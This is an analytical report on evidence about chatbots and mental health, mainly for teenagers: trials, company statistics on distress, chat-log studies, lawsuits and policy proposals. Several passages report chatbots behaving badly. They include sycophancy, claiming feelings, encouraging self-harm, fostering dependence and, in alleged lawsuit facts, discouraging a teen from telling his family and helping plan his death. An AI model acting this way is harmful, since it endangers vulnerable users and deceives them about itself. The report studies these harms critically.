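### Trials with ordinary ChatGPT

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to use the chatbot or not. If the groups are large, each has about the same share of lonely people, busy people and people with unhelpful parents, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from what the researchers assigned.

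Three trials tested ordinary ChatGPT in adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Fang, Liu and colleagues had people talk to it every day. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), Kuta, Novak and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a therapy app and with no chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid regular users to stop using it.

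| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, average age 40 | 28 days | Nine versions of daily ChatGPT use, with text or voice and different topics | Small differences between versions |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults, average age 38, none in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | Nine conversations with ChatGPT, nine therapy app sessions, or neither | Fewer depressive symptoms with either chatbot |
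| Zhao and colleagues | 625 regular ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | 14 days without AI assistants, or one day | Slightly less loneliness without AI |

The OpenAI and MIT trial is the best known of the three, and people often misread it. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot. But everyone had to chat for at least five minutes a day and participants chose whether to go on longer, so on the effects of time spent, the trial is only another follow-up study. Someone whose marriage fell apart during the study might well have chatted longer, and their loneliness would then look like an effect of heavy use.

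The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop. The randomized conditions had small effects. People assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

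The ChatGPT group in the trial by Kuta and colleagues comes closest to the behavior in the RAND survey. The researchers told participants to talk about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. The group's scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell 2.47 points more than those of people with no chatbot. Patients generally need a difference of about 3.3 points to notice an improvement. A second depression scale, an anxiety scale and a well-being scale showed no significant change.

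That result is weaker than its P value of 0.02 suggests. Kuta and colleagues did not plan the comparison in advance or correct for testing four outcomes. The simplest correction would require a P value below 0.0125. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Only 60% of the ChatGPT group and 65% of the group without a chatbot completed the final survey. If people who found ChatGPT annoying or upsetting were more likely to drop out, those who remained would look better off than the full group.

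Zhao and colleagues instead studied what happens when people stop using AI. A browser extension blocked dozens of AI services, and participants who stayed away for the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus. The two-week group became less lonely than the group that gave up AI for a single day, by about 0.1 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. Their mood and general well-being did not change.

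These participants rarely used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had gone back to asking friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked AI. A teenager who asks ChatGPT for help with algebra homework may likewise have one less reason to message a classmate.

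Zhao and colleagues sized the trial to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant results tend to overestimate it. One in five participants did not finish, and the dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (25.7%) than in the two-week group (14.1%), probably because the one-day group's bonus was much smaller. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone who felt unable to do without it.

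The results of the last two trials are compatible. A person could feel less depressed after nine conversations about her troubles and still spend less time with her friends because she asks ChatGPT about everything else. Both effects are small, and neither trial lasted long enough to show which would be larger over a year.

### Trials with companion and therapy chatbots

Companion chatbots have done little to reduce loneliness when researchers gave the comparison group another activity. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial led by psychologist Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. It involved nearly 300 first-semester students, who were at about the age when chatbot use is highest. Some texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, others chatted daily with a companion chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible, and the rest wrote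 one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted with another student became less lonely.

A 21-day trial with 183 people had a similar result. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that people who chatted daily with an AI companion did no better or worse in loneliness or relationships than those who played word games.

Therapy and wellness chatbots have had better results. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports on 106 Americans diagnosed with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or an eating disorder who used Therabot. A comparison group of 104 people stayed on a waiting list until the eight-week study ended. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average. Depressed people who volunteer for a trial often improve without treatment, so the 51% overstates the chatbot's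 effect. Comparison with a waiting list also makes a treatment look better, because the people on the list know they are getting nothing yet.

Two trials with university students also reported benefits. Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, describes a 12-week trial in Israel that found modest improvements in anxiety and depression and no serious adverse effects. The trial's abstract, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), adds that students who felt they had a good working relationship with the chatbot improved more. How students felt about the chatbot was not randomized, and students who are getting better may grow fonder of whatever they are using.

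In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students at several universities who received a wellness app called Flourish had more positive emotions than the comparison group. Their loneliness also fell faster, but the app doesn't account for the whole decline, because loneliness fell in both groups as students made friends over the semester.

### Why the therapy results don't carry over

The finding that Therabot halved depression is weak evidence that ChatGPT is safe for a 15-year-old who confides in it, because almost everything that made the result possible is missing from her situation. Clinicians helped build Therabot for treatment, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger and could step in. Its users were adults with a diagnosis who had agreed to be followed in a study.

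A teenager may choose a chatbot because it is already on her phone, and may use it once or for three hours a night. If it agrees that her friends hate her, nobody else will read the reply. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, describes the evidence that structured therapy chatbots relieve symptoms as stronger but "domain-specific", and notes that more of the research on companion chatbots is observational or interview-based.

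Age is another reason for caution. Nagata, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent Health and Generative AI*, describe adolescence as a sensitive period of development when young people are particularly vulnerable to effects on their health. Even the trials with students mostly involve people of about 20. The average age was 20.8 in Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*. None of the trials described here recruited schoolchildren. Kuta and colleagues note that a 2025 meta-analysis on young people included only three studies of generative chatbots. Hopelab's *We Still Have Time* reports that its team searched federal grants and published papers for research on adolescents and generative AI and "couldn't find much".

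However, in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as the therapy app, so designing an app specifically for therapy may matter less for short-term relief than clinicians assume. But the trial was too small to show that the two were equal, and its data are consistent with a moderate advantage for either.

Small trials also provide little evidence about rare, serious harms, which can occur even when users improve on average. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have about a 10% chance of including any such case (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁶). The RAND survey implies 8.2 million young users, and the same rate would mean serious harm to 8,200 of them.

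### A trial that would answer the question

Parents and doctors need a trial that recruits several thousand teenagers who already ask a general-purpose chatbot for mental health advice. Researchers would randomly assign half to stop using it for that purpose and let the other half continue. They would follow both groups for at least six months, measuring depression, loneliness, time with friends and whether the teenagers had told an adult or seen a professional. Zhao and colleagues have shown that blocking chatbot access works for two weeks, but a trial with teenagers would have to keep homework help available, or it would also measure the effect of losing it.

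The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. To detect an effect of 0.1, the size that Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness, each group would need about 1,570 teenagers at the end, or nearly 4,000 in total at the start if one in five dropped out. Suicide attempts would be far harder to study. About 2.9% of 12- to 17-year-olds attempt suicide in a year, and to detect a rise of a quarter in that rate, the trial would need roughly 9,400 per group.

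Parental permission is a bigger obstacle to a trial than money or recruitment. Researchers normally need a parent's permission to enroll a minor, and most users in the RAND survey had told no one about their chatbot use. Asking for permission would reveal that use to parents, and the teenagers who refused for that reason are the ones researchers most need to study. An ethics board can sometimes waive parental permission, for example when asking would put the child at risk, but it might hesitate if the trial involves suicidal teenagers.

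Both groups would also face risks. Teenagers assigned to stop using chatbots could lose their only outlet if they have nobody else to talk to, while those in the other group would keep using a product that fails many safety tests. A trial is ethical only if experts don't know which group will do better. Given the mixed evidence so far, that is probably true for teenagers with ordinary stress, but a trial would be hard to defend for those in immediate danger. Excluding them would leave out the cases that worry people most.

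Researchers running a trial also have a duty to respond if they can read the conversations and a participant writes that she wants to die. But the trial would then be testing a supervised chatbot, unlike the ones teenagers use at home. If the researchers choose not to see the conversations, they may miss a preventable death. As a compromise, they could regularly screen everyone in both groups by questionnaire and offer care to anyone at risk. This would protect participants but shrink the difference the trial is trying to measure.

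A less risky trial would compare two versions of the same chatbot. With consent, a company could randomly assign teenagers' accounts to its usual product or a version that more often suggests talking to a specific person they trust. Nobody would lose access, and researchers could see within months whether more teenagers confided in someone. They would not learn whether either version is better than no chatbot, and they would depend on the company for access to its users, as Fang and colleagues did when they worked with OpenAI.

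Researchers can also leave the riskiest steps until last. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, had a chatbot hold sessions with artificial users and asked clinical experts to judge how well it delivered the treatment. A version that passed could next be tested with 18- to 21-year-olds, who can consent for themselves and make up half of the users in the RAND survey, and only then with younger teenagers. But trials have difficulty keeping up with new models. Kuta and colleagues ran their trial with GPT-4o in the winter of 2024–2025, and newer models had replaced it by the time they published in April 2026.

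## What conversation records and court cases show

Chatbot companies already have records of conversations that researchers running a trial would need months to collect. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some totals from their records. Outside researchers have studied small sets of conversations and forum posts, and bereaved families have quoted other conversations in lawsuits.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

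The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI did not give a user total with its percentages. The Decoder, a technology news site, converted them into numbers of people by assuming roughly 800 million weekly users:

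| Possible sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which includes no new figures on distress. If 0.15% of users still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 1.35 million people.

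The weekly figure gives only a wide range for the yearly one. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, and 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%, or about 62 million people, if they were different people each week. OpenAI has not said where in this range the true figure lies.

Many of the 1.2 million people may have received a good reply, so the figure is also not a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI estimated that an update made replies 65% less likely to fall short of its standards on suicide and self-harm, but it did not publish how often they fell short. The rate could have dropped from 20% to 7%, for example, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one reply a week, the first drop would leave 84,000 poor replies a week and the second 8,400.

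### How a classifier produces the percentage

To produce such a figure, the company writes definitions of what counts, such as a statement of intent to die, and asks clinicians to review them. There are hundreds of millions of conversations, so the company uses a classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories, to apply the definitions to users' messages. It then divides the number of users with at least one flagged conversation by the number of active users.

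Errors matter a great deal when a classifier is looking for something rare. Let π be the true share of users who show the sign, s the share of them that the classifier catches, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

sπ + f(1 − π).

Each row of this table uses invented error rates, and in each one the classifier would flag 0.15% of users:

| True cases caught | Other users flagged by mistake | True share of users | People per week |
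|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
| 80% | 0.05% | 0.125% | 1.0 million |
| 50% | None | 0.30% | 2.4 million |

OpenAI's detection methods could wrongly flag a student who asks for help with a short story about suicide, or miss a boy who uses a euphemism. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it did not publish the rate of either error. In an earlier post about the software that blocks harmful content, OpenAI said failures usually happened because the classifier underestimated how serious a message was.

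### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI's main figures are for people. For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic used an automated tool to search about 4.5 million conversations and exclude requests for stories and other written content. People were seeking interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or romantic roleplay in 131,484 of the 4.5 million conversations (2.9%). Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

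The 2.9% is a share of conversations, so it is compatible with RAND's 19.2%, which is a share of people. If every user had 30 conversations and emotional ones occurred at random, about 59% of users would have at least one (1 − 0.971³⁰ ≈ 0.59). If the emotional conversations were instead concentrated in as few users as possible, only 2.9% of users would have any.

Users' language became slightly more positive between the start and end of these conversations. That may only be because people usually describe a problem first and discuss what to do about it later. Anthropic acknowledges this and did not measure how anyone felt afterward.

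Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, people asked what they should do in their own lives. This category is broader than the company's earlier one and includes careers and money, so the rise from 2.9% to 6% is not evidence of growth.

An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships, which trouble many teenagers. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, which fits what researchers found when they posed as teenagers. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in difficult relationship conversations.

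In another study, Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for interactions that could leave people with less control over their own lives. The Decoder reports that the people affected initially rated these conversations positively. This is another reason to be cautious about RAND's finding that 91.7% of users considered chatbot advice helpful.

### Why minors are hard to see in company data

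Claude's users must be at least 18, so Anthropic's studies describe adults and perhaps some teenagers who lied about their age. Teenagers can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not break down its distress figures by age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) analyzes use by inferred age, but it only compares people under 35 with older users.

Even a serious problem among American minors would barely change the worldwide rate that OpenAI publishes. Suppose 10 million of them use ChatGPT each week. At the overall rate of 0.15%, 15,000 would show signs of suicidal planning. If their rate were three times as high, 45,000 would, and the extra 30,000 would raise the worldwide rate from 0.150% to 0.154%, which OpenAI would still report as 0.15%.

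A separate figure for minors would have its own errors. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult would count as an adult unless software guessed her age from how she wrote or what she asked about.

### Conversations from 19 people who reported harm

Totals also leave out what people and chatbots said to each other. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The Stanford-led team found participants through a survey, a support group and referrals from journalists. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions (fixed false beliefs).

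They wrote definitions for 28 kinds of message and had a language model apply them to the whole collection. The results included the following:

- Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages.
- In 21.2% of its messages, the chatbot implied that it was conscious or had feelings.
- More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy.
- After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as after other messages.

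The 70% can't be compared with Anthropic's 9% because it is a share of messages, while the 9% is a share of conversations. Moore and colleagues' definition also includes restating what the user has said, which counselors do to show they are listening. The link between romance and long conversations could run in either direction, since someone already absorbed may be more likely both to declare love and to keep typing.

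Two of the researchers checked every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, so 15% and 38% were false alarms. Those proportions would probably be larger in ordinary conversations, where such messages are much rarer.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9% of cases, which is only about seven messages, but one of the 19 people died by suicide. The results on violence are less clear because the paper gives both 17% and 33% for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts.

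Only four participants gave their ages, which ranged from 30 to 55, so the logs provide no direct evidence about teenagers. Most of the conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't tell how often, if at all, the same sycophantic phrases appear in the logs of people who came to no harm.

### Teenagers' posts about Character.AI

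Researchers at Drexel University studied what teenagers wrote about chatbots on Reddit. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) searched the site's Character.AI forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 with words such as "addict", "attach" and "obsess". Removing duplicates and deleted posts left 5,535. A language model picked out 497 that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, and the researchers narrowed these to 318 by hand.

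| Theme | Share of the 318 posts |
|---|---|
| Frustrated with their own use | 18.9% |
| Emotionally attached to a character | 13.5% |
| Put Character.AI ahead of everything else | 12.6% |
| Used it to cope with distress or escape from problems | 12.3% |
| Ashamed of their use | 5.7% |
| Used it less after gaining friends, a partner or other interests | 5.7% |
| Returned after quitting | 4.7% |
| Family or friends had expressed concern | 3.1% |

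Some teenagers wrote that they had lost sleep, skipped classes or stopped answering a friend. Others had created a character to act as a father, or felt they had abandoned their characters after deleting the app. Namvarpour and colleagues compared these accounts with six features of behavioral addiction, including withdrawal and relapse, but they did not diagnose anyone.

The percentages don't measure how common these problems are among teenagers who use Character.AI. The researchers searched for posts containing words about attachment and addiction, and a teenager who chats with a character for ten minutes and then gets on with her day has no reason to write one. Those who did post may not have mentioned everything they felt, so the real share of them who felt ashamed could be well above 5.7%.

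The study is more useful for showing how a habit can develop. One teenager used the app occasionally at first and then every day as depression set in. This account is consistent with distress leading to chatbot use, while the lost sleep and friendships are consistent with use making distress worse. Some users turned to the app less after making friends, which suggests they had been using it to make up for a lack of friends.

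### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become dependent on a character that engaged him in a romantic and sexual relationship. She also alleged that the company had designed the product to be addictive and had failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide. The suit also named Google and the company's founders. Character Technologies denied the allegations, according to the fact-checking organization PolitiFact.

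In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to go forward. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could amount to a violation of the law. The judge therefore did not find that a chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

No court will make that finding in this case unless the settlement fails. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) describes a mediated settlement with the family. The agreement is poor evidence about what happened, because companies settle even weak claims against them to avoid costs and publicity, as well as strong ones to avoid a verdict.

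Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company blaming high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) also cites serious revenue problems. The bankruptcy is not a judgment that the product harmed children.

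The bankruptcy does affect other families. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several had sued, saying their teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims have to seek a share of whatever money remains. A pause also delays or prevents the exchange of internal documents, which might have shown what the company knew about young users. Families may still be able to pursue claims against Google, which is not bankrupt.

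### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant over several months, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no one stepped in.

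OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility. PolitiFact reports that the company said Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Both sides' numbers could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, and Moore and colleagues found both kinds of reply in the logs they studied. The two sides disagree about whether the chatbot's answers to Adam contributed to his death and whether the company is legally responsible for them. His earlier risk factors don't settle whether the answers contributed, because people already at risk may be the most affected by a bad reply.

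Seven other plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025, not all of them over minors. By December 1, 2026, San Francisco Superior Court was handling 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In the case named in that title, a father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to suicide. It appears to be one of three suits that Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced in October.

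KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that it was still unresolved in the autumn of 2026 whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible for such deaths. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances. The company has an interest in saying so, but plaintiffs' lawyers do choose which messages to quote.

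Eight state attorneys general also announced lawsuits on October 14, 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they aren't eight independent investigations. The number of lawsuits can rise because lawyers and families have learned that suing is possible, even if the number of deaths linked to chatbots has not changed.

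### What each kind of evidence can establish

To find out whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide, researchers need to compare the suicide rate among users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots. Company totals give the number of users but not what happened to them, and lawsuits describe deaths without showing how many other teenagers had similar conversations and lived.

Lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to. If 10 million teenagers use a chatbot, and 500 of them would die by suicide in a year without it, then 450 die if the chatbot contributes to 20 additional deaths and prevents 70. If it contributes to 70 and prevents 20, 550 die. Families could bring the same 20 lawsuits in either case, and no court file would include a teenager who survived because a chatbot persuaded her to wake her mother.

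Court cases can show that a chatbot's safeguards failed, even though they cannot show how often this happens. If an authentic transcript shows a chatbot helping a child plan his death, the safeguards failed in that conversation, and the company should fix them even if most users benefit. Lawsuits, unlike surveys, can also force a company to hand over documents showing when it learned of a problem.

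A civil court asks whether the company's conduct probably caused one particular death. Researchers usually start from the relative risk, RR, which is the death rate among users divided by the rate among comparable nonusers. If RR is above 1 and the chatbot prevents no deaths, the share of users' deaths due to the chatbot is about

(RR − 1) / RR.

If the relative risk of harm from chatbot use were 1.1, chatbots would account for about 9% of cases among users. That share reaches 50% only when the risk doubles. A family could still win a lawsuit at a relative risk of 1.1, because the messages in their case might be much stronger evidence of causation than the average risk is. A verdict for that family would not show that chatbots are dangerous to most teenagers.

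### Connecting conversations with outcomes

Researchers could learn much more by linking chat records to health records. A chatbot company would supply each account's age group, dates of use, distress flags and the type of reply the chatbot gave. Health agencies would supply records of deaths and emergency visits for self-harm. An independent body would match the two sets of records, remove names and let approved researchers analyze the results on a secure system.

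Studying rare outcomes would require records on very many people. In the example with 500 expected deaths, chance alone could move the yearly total by about 44 (1.96 × √500), so records on 10 million teenagers would be barely enough to detect a 10% change, or 50 deaths. Emergency visits are more common, so researchers could study them with fewer accounts.

Linked records would share the main weakness of surveys, which is that distressed teenagers may use chatbots more. It would be better to compare teenagers who wrote similar messages but received different replies. When a company introduces a safer model gradually, some accounts get it weeks before others for reasons unrelated to the users' health. Researchers could check whether the teenagers who got it early were less likely to need emergency care later than those who got it late.

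A smaller study could ask the parents of teenagers who had died by suicide or attempted it for permission to study their children's chat logs. It could also collect logs from other teenagers of the same age with similar levels of depression, which would provide the comparison group that Moore and colleagues lacked. The study would still miss teenagers who had deleted their conversations or whose families refused.

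Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymized data on harmful events and on worrying conversations that did not end in reported harm. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance, because a transcript can't show whether they followed it or whom they would have asked instead. Interviews would be less intrusive than matching medical records, but would miss anyone who had died or did not want to reply.

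Privacy is the strongest objection to all of this. Many teenagers confided in a chatbot because they expected no one else to read what they wrote, and removing a name doesn't always hide who wrote a detailed account of a family. In the dispute over Character.AI's records, state attorneys general told the court two days after the company's bankruptcy filing that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In December 2026, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer would get adults' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects those users from a new owner, but if the company then deletes the records, researchers will lose one of the largest collections of conversations between teenagers and companion chatbots.

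## The safety rules people have called for

McBain and colleagues suggested that parents, clinicians and educators ask young people about chatbots. They also wrote that policymakers urgently need to understand the role chatbots play in young people's mental health care, but they proposed no regulation. In RAND's press release, Jonathan Cantor added that these conversations with young people should cover the role chatbots "should and should not play". Hao Yu told Powell in August that companies had promised guardrails, but that evidence was lacking on how they were keeping those promises.

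This restraint is appropriate because the survey measured neither the quality of the advice nor what happened to the people who took it. Speaking for himself on the RAND podcast in March, before the survey came out, McBain called for much more: public benchmarks, regular audits with penalties, human reviewers for emergencies, age checks, and clinical trials of products sold for mental health.

### Who used the finding

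John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), cited the survey within days of its publication. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, he asked Congress for crisis referrals, stricter testing of products that minors use, privacy limits and a ban on chatbots posing as clinicians. On April 22, before the survey was published, the AMA had urged Congress to strengthen chatbot safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026).

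The Washington Times (2026) reported the survey alongside a warning from C. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association that there is "absolutely no consensus in the field" that chatbots can replace therapy. Wright made the remark at an expert panel, not in response to the survey. The panel met on January 14, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*.

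Others made similar demands without citing the RAND figure. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on June 23, and neither senator mentions the survey in the statements quoted in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The Jed Foundation relied on its own survey of students when it briefed more than 200 congressional staff, advocates and researchers on July 21. At the briefing, Hanae Noirbent, one of the foundation's youth advisers, asked for guardrails but also said that AI could direct young people to the 988 crisis line.

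At the same briefing, Stephanie Haridopolos of the Surgeon General's office called for "urgent action" and pointed to the office's warning about screen use. The federal health department had released that warning on May 20, before the RAND survey appeared (HHS, 2026). The warning covers screens of all kinds, and officials compiled it without a formal systematic review, according to Good Morning America.

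Several of the main proposals predate the survey's publication in 2026. In October 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would keep minors off companion chatbots. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* describes a warning letter that 44 state attorneys general sent to technology companies.

Opponents of strict rules cite the same kind of figure. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) cites "one in eight" adolescents as a sign that chatbots could help fill gaps in care. The figure matches the earlier RAND survey, but Ambrose credits it to Stanford University.

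### What the 19.2% adds

Both sides can use the number because it measures only how many people a rule might affect. The net benefit of a rule is roughly

N × (h × p − b × q),

where N is the number of users, h is the average harm per user without the rule, and p is the fraction of that harm the rule prevents. The average benefit per user is b, and q is the fraction of it that the rule takes away. The RAND survey estimates N. A larger N makes a good rule more valuable and a bad rule more damaging, but it can't show which kind a rule is.

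The fixed costs of a safety measure such as a national testing program would be much easier to justify for 8.2 million users than for 8,000.

### Age checks

A company can check users' ages by asking for a birth date, inspecting an ID, or estimating age from a selfie or from how someone uses an account. It can then block minors or give them a more protective version, and the second option is closer to what McBain has in mind. Some evidence supports the protective version. In Mock and colleagues' tests, chatbots failed far fewer safety criteria when they had the user's age range and instructions to put a teenager's safety first.

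The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, objects that age checks require companies to collect more sensitive data. Ambrose adds that some adults have no ID and that children can easily lie about a birth date. Checking age from a selfie is less intrusive, and Ambrose cites a 99.3% success rate for one company's software with 13- to 17-year-olds. That figure isn't enough to judge the method, because software that classified everyone as a minor would score 100%. If the company's software also misclassified 3% of 100 million adults as minors, 3 million adults would have to prove their age.

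Ambrose would instead have parents set a "child flag" on a device, which apps would have to check. This needs little new data but doesn't protect a child whose parents never set it. Another answer to the privacy objection is to give adults mistaken for minors more cautious replies instead of locking them out. Mistakes would then do less harm, so a company could rely on a rougher estimate of age and collect less information.

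A rule that covers only people under 18 would leave out about half of the users in the RAND survey, including the age group with the highest rate of use.

### A ban on companion chatbots for minors

Hawley's bill would enforce its ban with age checks. The case for a ban rests mainly on tests such as the one by Brewster and colleagues, in which companion chatbots gave appropriate advice far less often than general-purpose ones.

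Ambrose argues that a ban would cut young people off from support available at any hour. In Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* (2025), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, criticizes an earlier bill for grouping "therapeutic communication" with companion bots, which could keep teenagers from useful therapy tools. The loss could be serious for some, because most of the young people in Surgo Health's survey who used AI for their mental health said they had no one they trusted to confide in.

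Supporters can reply that these teenagers would still have general-purpose chatbots, most of which did better in the tests. Companion chatbots also did little to reduce loneliness in trials. But a teenager attached to a particular character may not switch, and none of the trials tested what happens when a 14-year-old loses access to that character.

Defining which chatbots to ban is also difficult, because ChatGPT can act as a friend too. A broad ban could take away a homework tool, while a narrow one would leave an easy substitute. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to write rules that exempt some of their key products. The RAND survey didn't cover which chatbots people used, so it can't show how many of the 4.0 million minors it estimates are users would be affected by a ban.

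Ambrose also argues that bans may violate the First Amendment, since they restrict what minors can read and what adults can read without proving their age. A state that restricts speech because of its content usually has to show that the law is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling interest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation rather than causation. Most research on teenagers and chatbots has the same weakness. Supporters of bans can answer that they regulate a product's design rather than speech, but this is legally disputed.

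Rules about how chatbots behave may avoid some of these problems. In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a bill that would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

### Crisis detection and referral

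Whyte, McBain and Ambrose all want chatbots to recognize suicidal thoughts and direct users to help, though they disagree about much else. The need is clearest for companion chatbots, which rarely made a crisis referral in Liao and colleagues' tests. McBain said on the RAND podcast that some chatbots had answered very risky questions about suicide with only an error message.

A company could comply by displaying a phone number and changing little else. Schleider and Morris warn that this could protect the company without helping the teenager. A better rule would also require the chatbot to ask about the danger and keep refusing harmful requests, both of which testers can check.

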